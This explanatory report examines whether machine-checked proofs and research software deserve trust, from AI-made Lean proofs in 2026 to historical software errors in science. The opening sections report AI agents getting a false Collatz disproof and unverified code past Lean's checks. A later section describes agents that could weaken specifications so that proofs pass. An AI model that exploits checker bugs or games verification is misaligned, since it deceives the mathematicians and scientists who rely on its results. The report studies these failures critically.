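In July 2026 an AI system produced an invalid formal disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians expect this to be true, but nobody has proved it.

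*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) places the case among several that summer in which AI agents got unverified code or false axioms past Lean's auditing commands. Nanoda, which was written separately from Lean's kernel, also accepted the disproof. DeMillo and Lipton attribute this to blind spots the two designs share.

A second checker with the same fault as the first adds little, just like a replication that repeats the original study's flaw. Suppose each of two checkers would accept one in 100 invalid proofs designed to fool it. If their faults are unrelated, about one in 10,000 of these proofs would get past both, but if they have the same fault, one in 100 still would.

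*Calabi-Yau at 50* describes Lean's compiler as "an incorruptible referee" for training systems that search for proofs, but the Collatz case suggests more caution. A system rewarded whenever a proof passes earns the same reward for exploiting a bug in the checker as for finding a valid proof. Such a bug can be used to prove anything, including results that everyone expects. A false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would attract less suspicion than a disproof of Collatz, because most mathematicians already believe the hypothesis.

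On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a different bug in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of an OpenAI model. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to prove any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have had cruder ways to cheat. For proofs that may be dishonest, the developers recommend a separate tool called comparator, which the bug did not affect.

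Nanoda also accepted the Riemann proof in November, but after the summer its verdict alone would have been weak evidence. The case for the proof is much stronger because the certifiers compared its statement with Mathlib's, removed the original code from the process, and used two formally verified checkers.

### Papers that do not match their proofs

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) says that about ten thousand AI agents worked for 88 hours on a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. The human-readable report is 166 pages long.

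On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study of the paper's proof and the Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the team showed that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

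If so, the Lean check establishes the theorem but lends no support to the paper's written argument, which was not checked in Lean. A mathematician who borrows a step from page 90 would be relying on reasoning that no machine has checked and few people have read. She might never find out that the step was unchecked, because she had heard that the result was formally verified.

On the day Hansen's study appeared, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an experimental model, covering 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. DeMillo and Lipton count 162 machine-verified papers, or 22% of the manuscripts. The two figures are compatible if each group has one main result, since 42% of 372 is about 156. By either count, most of the release still needed people to read and check it.

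Corrections began almost at once. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after somebody identified a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. That is 17 of 722, or 2.4%, which is a poor guide to the final error rate because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. A kernel always catches mistakes like a wrong sign in the middle of an argument, so the case for formalising the remaining results is strong.

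Anyone with a computer can check formal proofs. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the proofs in the release and confirming that they passed, though he admits he did not understand any of them. A human referee could not check a proof without understanding it. McBurnett also could not have confirmed that the proofs matched the manuscripts, and as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard complained at the Royal Society that month, the AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

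Outsiders could not do even McBurnett's kind of check on one later result. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. That is cautious, but for now everyone else has to take the word of OpenAI and the five physicists.

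### Eighteen human assessments

On 1 August, before these releases, OpenAI announced ten other results, all with Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results, one to three per result. It found that no confirmed substantive error in any of the main results had survived further examination. Sienicki and Sienicki were involved in the review project that produced the assessments, and the number of assessments should not be taken as the number of independent reviewers.

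Their most useful contribution is to distinguish the theorem that Lean checked, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement that the publicity describes. An error could make any two of these differ. For example, OpenAI's formal theorem gives an infinite family of counterexamples to a well-known conjecture. Another mathematician later confirmed that the conjecture is false by giving a single pair of counterexamples, which doesn't yet confirm the full theorem.

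The one error that a reviewer thought he had found was introduced by the software his own side used to extract the text from the PDF. The software dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. An early assessment therefore objected that a formula in the sixth result had its condition the wrong way round. The objection was correct for the extracted formula but not for the one in the manuscript, and the project withdrew it.

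Two reviewers disagreed about the eighth result. One asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because the paper compressed several steps too much for anyone to check them independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the result as incompletely verified, which seems right for the manuscript. But the result also has a Lean proof, so the reviewer's doubt bears more on whether people can follow the written argument than on whether the theorem is true. Reviewers would probably do more good by checking the definitions and whether the Lean proof matches the paper than by reviewing steps that Lean's kernel has already checked.

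### Whether trust has only moved

DeMillo and Lipton think machine checking does not address how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that this belief comes from a social process in which mathematicians read, criticise, generalise and use the theorem. They see OpenAI's October release as pollution that uses up the limited attention this process depends on. They also argue that formal verification still requires trust but hides it in software.

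Part of DeMillo and Lipton's case concerns definitions. In 1750 Euler found that the corners, edges and faces of a solid satisfy V − E + F = 2. The formula works for a cube, which has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. It fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, where the answer is 0, and mathematicians needed another century to settle which solids the theorem covered. Formal software in 1750 would have checked Euler's proof against whatever definition he gave it, and DeMillo and Lipton are right that no kernel can settle the definition itself. Their claim that every formal statement of an interesting problem has this difficulty is less convincing, because the Riemann Hypothesis has had a settled meaning for a very long time.

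Another argument is that trusting a machine-checked proof leads to a regress. A mathematician who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it, and the operating system underneath. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that inspecting a program's code cannot establish that it is safe, because the tools used to inspect and compile it may be compromised. If compromised tools let a false theorem into a shared library, it could support any number of others.

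Their chain includes links that don't belong there, such as the AI model that generated the argument. Nobody has to trust the model, because a correct kernel rejects a bad proof from any source. To guard against errors in the remaining links, people have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this makes a bug in one version unlikely to be present in another. The Collatz case shows that versions with a shared design can still have the same bug.

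A verified checker goes further, because its developers have proved that it accepts only valid proofs. That proof has its own formal statement, and another program has checked it, so the regress doesn't end. But the Riemann proof could be wrong only if several programs failed together, including two that have been proved sound, or if the logic they all implement were inconsistent. A sceptic would otherwise have to rely on a few referees, none of whom could finish reading the argument.

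Machine-checked proofs shift trust from referees to the proof checker's kernel, which more people can inspect. The kernel is short enough for experts to study, and it checks every theorem in the same way. When someone discovers an attack on it, the repair helps everyone, whereas a referee's missed step in a long proof leads to no such shared improvement.

Guu's experience suggests that the heaviest burden now falls on the people who maintain the libraries. Mathlib and Lean keep changing, and an update can alter a definition that other projects rely on. A project can stay on an old version, but then it misses later corrections. To connect the two libraries behind the Moonshine proof, Guu's team first had to move one of them to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, and the finished proof depends on a private copy that somebody will have to maintain. Guu calls unreviewed definitions "semantic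 debt", because later work builds on them while the effort needed to check them grows. An AI model can produce a library in days, but a maintainer has to understand it before taking responsibility for its meaning.

### Correct before anyone understands it

A traditional proof convinces readers that a theorem is true and explains why. People had little reason to separate these two functions when the only way to check a proof was to follow it. The Riemann proof convinces readers that the theorem is true but so far has not explained why. Buzzard remarked in November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett).

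Some think that a machine-checked proof doesn't count as a proof if people can't understand it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. DeMillo and Lipton complain that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

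The dispute is partly about the meaning of "proof", much as Levy's was about the meaning of "author". A yes-or-no answer is very useful to some people. Many published theorems begin with "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true", and confirming the hypothesis lets mathematicians drop that condition even if no one can explain why it holds. But DeMillo and Lipton are right that mathematicians also read proofs to find methods they can use, and a yes-or-no answer gives them none to try on related problems.

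Understanding a proof may also help people catch errors that a kernel can't. People who know why a theorem is true notice when a definition gives an odd result in a simple case, or when a claim conflicts with something else they know. If they stop reading proofs because a machine has already checked them, fewer people will be able to spot gaps between a formal statement and its intended meaning.

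Terence Tao, a mathematician who works with these tools, wants his profession to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing results and finding the right proof to replace the first. Jonathan Keating of Oxford has some hope that there will be plenty to digest. Researchers who analysed OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis found mostly familiar ideas, but Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude's proof looked quite different to Keating at first glance.

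Mathematicians have started to digest the argument. Alpöge has said he wants to understand it better and simplify it, and Rubinstein posted a draft explaining the methods within two days of the release. The draft is in ordinary prose, so other mathematicians will have to check it by reading it.

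## Software errors that changed published results, and who was blamed

Most published science depends on ordinary programs that no proof checker has verified, and their faults can go unnoticed for years. Five well-known cases differ widely in how people found the fault and who took the blame.

### A mirror-image protein

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang of the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves molecules across bacterial membranes. Related proteins help cancers and bacteria resist drugs. By 2005 his group had published four more papers on MsbA and another transporter, EmrE, but the structures in all five papers were wrong.

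The group used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers pass X-rays through a crystal and work out the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern of spots. Small differences in brightness between paired spots help them tell a structure from its mirror image. Jeffrey (2009) explains in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* that a program written in Chang's laboratory swapped the two members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference.

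The analysis has to locate a few heavy atoms in the crystal, and the swapped data led to the mirror image of their true arrangement. The swap alone should have produced a meaningless picture, but the two errors together produced a plausible mirror image of the protein. The group then built a model with normal handedness into this mirror image, so essentially every atom was in the wrong place.

Jeffrey deliberately reversed the sign in data from two other proteins, and the standard quality statistics hardly changed. At high resolution, a crystallographer would notice that the protein's spirals twist the wrong way, but this is very hard to see at the 4.5 ångström resolution of the first MsbA study. One warning sign was that the model fitted poorly to data held back for testing. Chang's group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once. This reduced the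 mismatch by seven percentage points, but the structure was still wrong.

Other researchers had doubts from the start. In *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London told Gawrylewski that his group knew the structure was wrong "but couldn't prove why". In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a sharper structure of a related protein that contradicted Chang's. Chang traced the fault to his program and retracted all five papers, which other papers had cited 729 times. He apologised, and corrected structures appeared in late 2007.

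Chang said he had not questioned the program's output at the time. Jeffrey blames the program less than a focus on getting the fit statistic into the "publishable range". Outsiders could not have found the swap by reading the source code, which was unavailable, and rerunning the program would have returned the same mirror image.

### Files in the wrong order

In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published Python scripts for identifying molecules by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). A chemist measures a sample's signals, called chemical shifts, and compares them with the shifts computed for a proposed structure. Most molecules switch between several shapes with different shifts, so the scripts take an average in which low-energy shapes count for more:

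weight of shape i = exp(−Gᵢ/RT) ÷ the sum of exp(−G/RT) over all shapes

Here G is a shape's free energy, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Suppose a molecule has two shapes with weights of 90% and 10%, and one of its carbon atoms has a shift of 120 in the common shape and 130 in the rare one. The weighted average is 121. If the script swaps the weights, the average becomes 129, and the chemist may reject the right structure.

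The scripts could pair energies with the wrong shifts because they read the two from separate sets of files and matched the files by their position in each list. Windows 10 listed both sets in the same order, but other systems did not always. ChemistryViews reports that the scripts gave wrong results on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and on one of two versions of macOS.

Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, found the problem in 2019 when his numbers did not match his colleagues' calculations. *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D* (Bhandari Neupane et al., 2019) reported the discovery alongside the compounds the team had been studying. The team also released scripts that sort the files first and warn the user of a possible mismatch.

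Nobody knows how many results were wrong. *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies* (Bender, 2019) counted 158 studies that cited the 2014 paper, but not all of them had used the scripts, and chemists rarely report their operating system. A provenance record that included the computing environment would have considerably narrowed the search for wrong results.

Willoughby praised the people who found his mistake for doing "a tremendous service to the community". The journal published an *Addendum* (2020) to the original paper. The RRID Resource Information Network, a registry of research tools, also added a warning to its entry for the scripts, *Willoughby–Hoye Python Scripts A-D*. People who look up the scripts will see the warning, but those who used them years ago may not.

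The Hawaiʻi team advised users to validate non-commercial software on their own systems, which places some of the responsibility on users. In a Python forum thread about the case, one programmer pointed out that the documentation says files are listed in arbitrary order, and wondered why people don't read it. Another replied that the code was older than that part of the documentation.

### Too much brain activity

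Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. In a common analysis, software keeps the voxels above a threshold and tests whether any cluster of neighbouring ones is too large to be noise. This test requires a model of how large noise clusters tend to be.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this model on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million group analyses as though these people had been performing tasks, so every significant finding was false. A sound method would have produced a false finding in only 5% of analyses. With a lenient threshold of P = 0.01 for including voxels, the rate could reach 50% or more.

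The main fault was in the software's statistical assumptions that the similarity between voxels fades quickly with distance and at the same rate across the brain. In real scans it fades more slowly, so noise forms larger clusters than these assumptions predict.

The team also found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI, one of the three main fMRI packages. AFNI's developers had fixed it by the time the team released an early version of the work, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015). News reports focused on this bug, but *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2017) gives an example in which fixing it reduced the false-positive rate only from 31.0% to 27.1%, about 15% of the excess over the intended 5%. The team could find the bug because AFNI, unlike Chang's program, is open source.

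*Cluster failure* contained an error of its own. Its summary questioned the validity of some 40,000 studies, which was roughly the entire fMRI literature. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Thomas Nichols, one of the three authors, regretted the number and worked out a better one:

40,000 papers × 80% with original data × 59% that corrected for multiple tests × 79% that used clusters × 24% with the lenient threshold ≈ 3,600

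He rounded this to 3,500. About 13,000 other papers had not corrected for multiple tests, which may be a larger problem than the one that made the news. The journal at first declined to publish an erratum because it would correct an interpretation rather than a fact. It later agreed, and *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) replaced the sentence in August. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst setting.

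Even those 2,500 are not necessarily wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better method. Most will never be properly reanalyzed because their authors did not share the data.

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping using random field theory*, replied that the failure was well known and occurs only with a low threshold. Their reply implies that much of the fault lies with researchers who used the wrong setting, though many of them probably just accepted the default. The package FSL used 0.01 by default, and 44 of the 68 FSL studies in the sample behind Nichols's estimate used that value. SPM, the package that Friston created, had a default of 0.001, and only 20 of its 298 studies used 0.01. People who set a default decide for most of their users, and they should take some responsibility for that decision.

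### Genes that turned into dates

Excel can convert the gene name SEPT2 into 2 September when a biologist opens or pastes a list of genes. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reports that researchers first described the problem in 2004. Its survey of 18 journals found such errors in about a fifth of papers with Excel gene lists.

The attention seems to have changed little. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, checked genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 with Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. This is higher than the earlier figure partly because they searched a wider range of journals and recognised dates that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers. Within their sample, the yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33%. The rate for papers in Nature was 44%, perhaps because they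 come with more and longer lists.

The extent of the harm from these errors is uncertain. *Gene Updater* describes how databases of biological pathways fail to recognise a gene name that has been converted to a date, so the gene drops out of any analysis that uses those databases. Losing one gene out of thousands may not change a paper's conclusion, but it could matter a great deal to someone who reuses the paper's gene list to study that gene.

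Abeysooriya and colleagues blame software developers, reviewers, editors, the researchers who made the gene lists, their senior colleagues, and universities that don't train biologists to analyse data. All of them could have helped prevent the errors, but none faced much of a penalty for leaving it to someone else. The committee that names human genes eventually renamed some of them so that spreadsheets would stop converting the names to dates. For example, SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. This was sensible, but it didn't cover every species or correct the errors already in print.

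### Five missing countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited their work in support of spending cuts. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the result, and Reinhart sent him the spreadsheet. One of its formulas stopped five rows too early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

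Herndon and his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, calculated average growth of 2.2% instead. The well-known spreadsheet mistake accounted for only about 0.3 points of the difference. Most of the rest came from missing years of data and the method of averaging. Reinhart and Rogoff had averaged each country's growth before averaging the countries, so one year in New Zealand (−7.6%) counted as much as 19 years in Britain. With seven countries in the group, that year contributed −1.1 points to the result.

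Reinhart and Rogoff promptly admitted the spreadsheet error, defended their other choices and published an erratum, and the paper remains in the literature. Rerunning the spreadsheet could expose the missing rows, but economists can reasonably disagree about whether the unit of the average should be a country or a year, which is a question about robustness.

### Where the blame went

| Case | Time before discovery | Who found it | Main target of blame | Outcome |
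|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | 5 years | A rival laboratory | The author | Five retractions |
| NMR scripts | 5 years | A user | Nobody in particular | New scripts and an addendum |
| Brain imaging | 15 years for the AFNI bug | Researchers testing the packages | Developers, then users | Better software |
| Gene names | Known since 2004, still common in 2020 | Other biologists | Everyone involved | New gene names |
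| Debt and growth | 3 years | A student | The authors | An erratum |

Authors received the most blame when they had both made the mistake and published the claim that depended on it. When thousands of people used a tool that one group had made, responsibility was spread so widely that hardly anyone had to answer for a particular paper. Blame therefore had little to do with how many papers were affected. Reinhart and Rogoff wrote in the New York Times that they had received threatening emails about a single short paper, while thousands of biologists with dates in their gene lists probably never heard from anyone about the errors.

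People also blamed the mistakes that were easiest to explain. A bug in AFNI and a formula that missed five rows drew more blame than the assumptions about noise and the weighting of countries, which distorted the results more but were too complicated for a headline.

Whether a paper was retracted depended mainly on how much of it still held after the error was corrected. A paper about a protein's structure has little value if the structure is wrong. The conclusions of many gene-list papers could hold even with a few genes missing. Nobody has redone the brain-imaging analyses to find out which of those papers' conclusions still hold.

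These cases are weak evidence on whether scientists get punished for reporting their own mistakes, because outsiders discovered the fault in nearly all of them. In *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), Susan Lu, Ginger Jin, Brian Uzzi and Benjamin Jones studied many retractions and found that a retraction typically reduced citations to an author's earlier papers, but not when the authors had reported the error themselves. This result is encouraging, though scientists who come forward may be more trustworthy to begin with, so reporting an error might not protect everyone equally. The Duke University cancer-signature case, in which outsiders' warnings went unheeded while patients were in trials, ended much worse, with lawsuits.

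After a Stanford laboratory found an error in its own code, the group discussed it at a weekly meeting and chose to focus on its process rather than on blame. The colleague who reviewed the code had read the main analysis script but not the data preparation script, which contained the error. The group had also been in a hurry to share the work. It would probably have learned less if the person who wrote the script had been afraid to discuss the error.

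### Recalling code that only one paper used

All these faults predate AI coding agents. In four of the five cases, the well-known mistake occurred while someone was moving or selecting data. A program swapped paired values, a script matched the wrong files, a spreadsheet converted names and a formula missed some rows. Jeffrey recommends using widely deployed, well-tested software to avoid such errors. An agent can call a trusted statistics library, but it usually writes new code to load the data, match records and decide which patients to include, so this advice applies to the part of the analysis where these mistakes were least common.

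Suppose 1,000 hospitals repeat the hip study, all using one shared package that counts patients on the rehabilitation ward as having gone home. Every result would be wrong, but any of the 1,000 teams could notice the error, the maintainers could fix the package once, and anyone could list the papers that used the faulty version.

Now suppose an AI agent writes a new script for each of the 1,000 hospitals and makes the same mistake in 5% of them. Only 50 results are wrong, a large improvement. But when someone finds the mistake in one script, there is no faulty version to recall and no maintainer who can repair the other 49. At two hours per script, checking all 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work.

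The 50 scripts might share a misunderstanding but have no line of code in common, so a text search could miss most of them. Provenance records that name the model would help narrow the search, but much less if the whole field used the same two or three models, because nearly every paper would then be suspect.

A recall could identify faulty scripts with a test instead of a version number. Eklund and colleagues discovered the problem with fMRI software by running it on data for which they knew the right answer. Someone who found the rehabilitation-ward mistake could publish records of 20 invented patients, five of whom move to the ward, along with the correct average stay. A computer could run every archived script on these records and flag those that return a different average. Nobody would have to read 1,000 scripts, and journals could run the same test on new submissions.

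It would work only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of. The scripts would also need data in a common format, or another program would have to convert the records for each script. Chang's error began in that kind of conversion. Formal verification might prevent some faults, such as mismatched files, but would not by itself have corrected the fMRI packages' assumptions about real brains.

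It is hard to establish whether errors in AI-written analysis code have already changed published results, because few authors disclose their use of AI and a correction might mention only a "coding error". In one near miss, an AI agent at Idaho National Laboratory left a term out of a tritium model, but people caught the mistake through review and testing.

If an error in a model-written script is found to have changed a published result, the authors will probably take the blame, since no separate toolmaker will have written the script. The model's developer can improve later models but cannot repair code already in other people's files. The authors may not be able to repair the script either if they never read it, and nobody can test it if they did not keep it.

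## Formally verified software in empirical research

Testing shows that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. Anyone who tested the NMR scripts only on Windows 10 would have found nothing wrong with them. Formal verification replaces the tests with a proof that the program meets its specification (a precise description of what it must do) on every input the specification allows.

### Keeping samples with their labels

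A specification has two main parts. The precondition is what must be true before a routine starts, and the postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. To prove that a loop gets from one to the other, a programmer also needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats.

Suppose a laboratory has one file with a reading for each tissue sample and another that labels each sample as tumour or healthy. Both files identify the samples by an ID, and this routine joins them:

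```
table = empty
for i = 1 to n:
    (id, reading) = readings[i]
    add (id, reading, labels[id]) to table
```

- Precondition: both files contain the same n IDs, and each ID occurs once in each file.
- Postcondition: the table has n rows, one per sample, and each row has the reading and the label that the files give for that ID.
- Invariant: after i repeats, the table has correct rows for the first i samples and nothing else.

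The invariant is true at the start, when the table is empty. The precondition guarantees that every sample's ID has a label, so each repeat adds the next sample with the label for its own ID, and the invariant remains true. For any number of samples n, the invariant covers all n after n repeats, which is the postcondition.

If the programmer had written `labels[i]` instead of `labels[id]`, the routine would match samples by position, as the NMR scripts did. The proof would then fail, because the precondition doesn't guarantee that the two files are in the same order. The programmer could add that guarantee to the precondition, but then whoever uses the routine would have to prove it.

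Postconditions are easy to get wrong. For example, a routine that shuffled the labels would satisfy the plausible postcondition "the table contains the same IDs, readings and labels as the files." No postcondition can help if a technician put the wrong label on a tube.

### A vibrating string

Proofs can also cover numerical programs, although these proofs take far more work. In *Trusting Computations*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012) verified a short C program that simulates a string tied down at both ends. The program divides the string into points and time into steps, then computes each point's next position from its last two positions and the latest positions of its neighbours.

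The answer contains two kinds of error. A grid of points only approximates a continuous string, and a computer rounds every number to about 16 digits. If Δx is the distance between points, Δt is the length of a time step, and A and B are constants, the proof guarantees that

total error ≤ A(Δx² + Δt²) + B/Δt²

A finer grid shrinks the first term, but shorter time steps mean more steps and more rounding, so the second term grows. Beyond some point, refining the grid makes the guarantee worse.

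Rounding was the harder part. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011), an earlier report on the program, explains that a bound that ignores how rounding errors cancel out can grow as fast as 2ᵏ, where k is the number of steps. After about 50 steps, the bound would be roughly as large as the string's own movement, and useless from then on.

The team instead treated each rounding error as a small disturbance that travels along the string like any other wave. No single error exceeds 78 × 2⁻⁵², in units of the string's largest possible displacement. Errors made l steps earlier contribute at most l + 1 times that amount, so after k steps:

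rounding error ≤ 78 × 2⁻⁵² × (1 + 2 + … + (k + 1)) = 78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2)

After 1,000 steps this bound is less than one hundred-millionth of the largest displacement. The calculation depends on one lemma that the team proved only on paper, because formalising it would have taken too much work. Without that lemma the bound would be about four times higher, still good enough for most purposes.

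Boldo and colleagues needed several person-months and more than 16,000 lines of proof script to verify a program of a few tens of lines. They called the effort "huge, if not frightening" and did not plan to repeat it for other equations picked at random. They also took the wave equation as given, so the proof doesn't establish that the equation describes any real string.

### The compiler and the operating system

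The wave-equation proof covers the C source code, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and others in France, comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source code does.

John Regehr's group at the University of Utah tested compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs, and by 2011 it had reported more than 325 bugs. The group found a few bugs in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed these, the group tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no other program that it translated wrongly. One of the bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of a PowerPC chip omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the proof, though valid for the chip as described, did not hold for the real one.

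An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, or roughly four hours per line, though about nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that others could reuse. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct.

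Such costs make sense for a compiler or kernel that millions of people may depend on, but they made no sense for an analysis script that one group would use for one paper.

### Lean outside mathematics

Scientists have so far used proof assistants more for their theories than for their analysis code. Tyler Josephson's group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, formalised two classic theories of adsorption, which describe how gas molecules stick to a surface. To complete the proofs in Lean, the group had to add mathematical conditions not stated in the original derivations.

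Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, did something similar for system identification, the field that infers how a machine or process behaves from its inputs and outputs. They took a standard textbook's lemma on recovering the random noise e in a system from a measurable disturbance v. One step of the textbook proof reorders an infinite sum, and Lean would not accept the step without a justification.

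The researchers then found a case in which the step fails. Let each disturbance be the current noise minus half the previous noise:

v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t − 1)

If the noise halves at every step, so that e(t) = 2⁻ᵗ, the two terms cancel and v is always zero. The textbook's method then wrongly recovers noise of zero. Real noise has no chance of following this pattern forever, so the lemma holds with probability one, and probably no engineer's results will change. But the exercise revealed a missing qualification in a 1999 textbook.

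Verified statistical software is rarer. In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill described Certigrad, a machine-learning system with a Lean proof that its random estimates of a gradient (the direction in which to adjust a model) are right on average. The proof treats numbers as exact, but the program rounds them, so the proof doesn't cover rounding error, the problem that took Boldo and colleagues so much work.

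### Proofs for about a dollar

AI systems can now write many of these proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean.

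The models' success depended heavily on the choice of language. On tasks from the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library that many scientists use, they solved 78% in Dafny and 7.6% in Lean. The gap arose partly because the Lean versions relied on a new feature. Bursuc and colleagues think Dafny was easier than Verus partly because it uses ideal mathematical numbers, so proofs don't have to account for the limits of a real machine.

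*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) tested models on 1,006 problems from programming competitions. Given a problem's description, the best model wrote correct code 97.51% of the time, but a correct specification only 57.16% of the time. Given both the specification and the code, it wrote an acceptable proof 13.82% of the time. It succeeded at all three from the description alone for 6.76% of the problems.

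The proof figure was out of date within five months. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the specifications and code into Lean, which turned the problems into 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. A second run, in which a cheaper model tried every theorem first, cost about $0.48 per proof.

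The two results are not directly comparable because the earlier model had a single attempt, while the later agents could test drafts as often as they liked in a verifier that Serbanuta and colleagues had built. But the newer model seems to account for much of the improvement. When the team tested it under the benchmark's own Verus protocol on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on only one.

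Proof therefore now takes little effort for short programs that use whole numbers and already have a specification. Xie and colleagues left out problems that needed floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals in most scientific programs, because Verus did not support them. Their results are thus of little use for estimating how much effort it would now take to verify the wave-equation program.

Somebody also has to check the specification. An expert who spends half an hour on it at $60 an hour costs 25 times as much as the median proof.

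### Verified against what?

A program can pass a verifier without being proved to do anything useful. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced another team's system for writing verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the system's programs on one benchmark. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. For most of the rest, the verifier proved little more than that the program was well formed and would finish running. The system's designers had used examples of correct output instead of postconditions, and the verifier assumed these examples without proving them.

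Vempaty and colleagues' system always ties a proof to a separate specification, but 11% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15% failed on another. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 will pass verification.

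People miss such gaps too. Xie and colleagues tested the specifications in their benchmark on deliberately wrong answers, which a good specification should reject. They found 60 incomplete postconditions in specifications that experts had already reviewed. One problem is to find the first and last positions of a number in a list, and its specification had allowed the answer "−9 and −8".

This kind of test would suit research code well. Before anyone proved the hip study's program correct, the surgeon could invent a patient who moves to the rehabilitation ward and check whether the specification accepts a length of stay that ends with the move. If it does, the specification needs to be revised. The surgeon wouldn't have to read any code to do this.

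An agent that writes both the specification and the program may build the same misunderstanding into both, and the proof will still pass. It could also weaken the specification to make its job easier. Serbanuta and colleagues guarded against this by letting agents edit only the proof and rejecting any submission that changed the theorem's statement by even one character. Journals that accept verified code should do the same and ask for a specification that a person or a different model wrote first.

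### From the sensor to the claim

Most studies have several stages between the instrument and the conclusion, and some can be specified more fully than others. Suppose again that the hip patients wear motion sensors.

Engineers can prove that a sensor's software doesn't lose or reorder readings, but not that the sensor is on the right patient.

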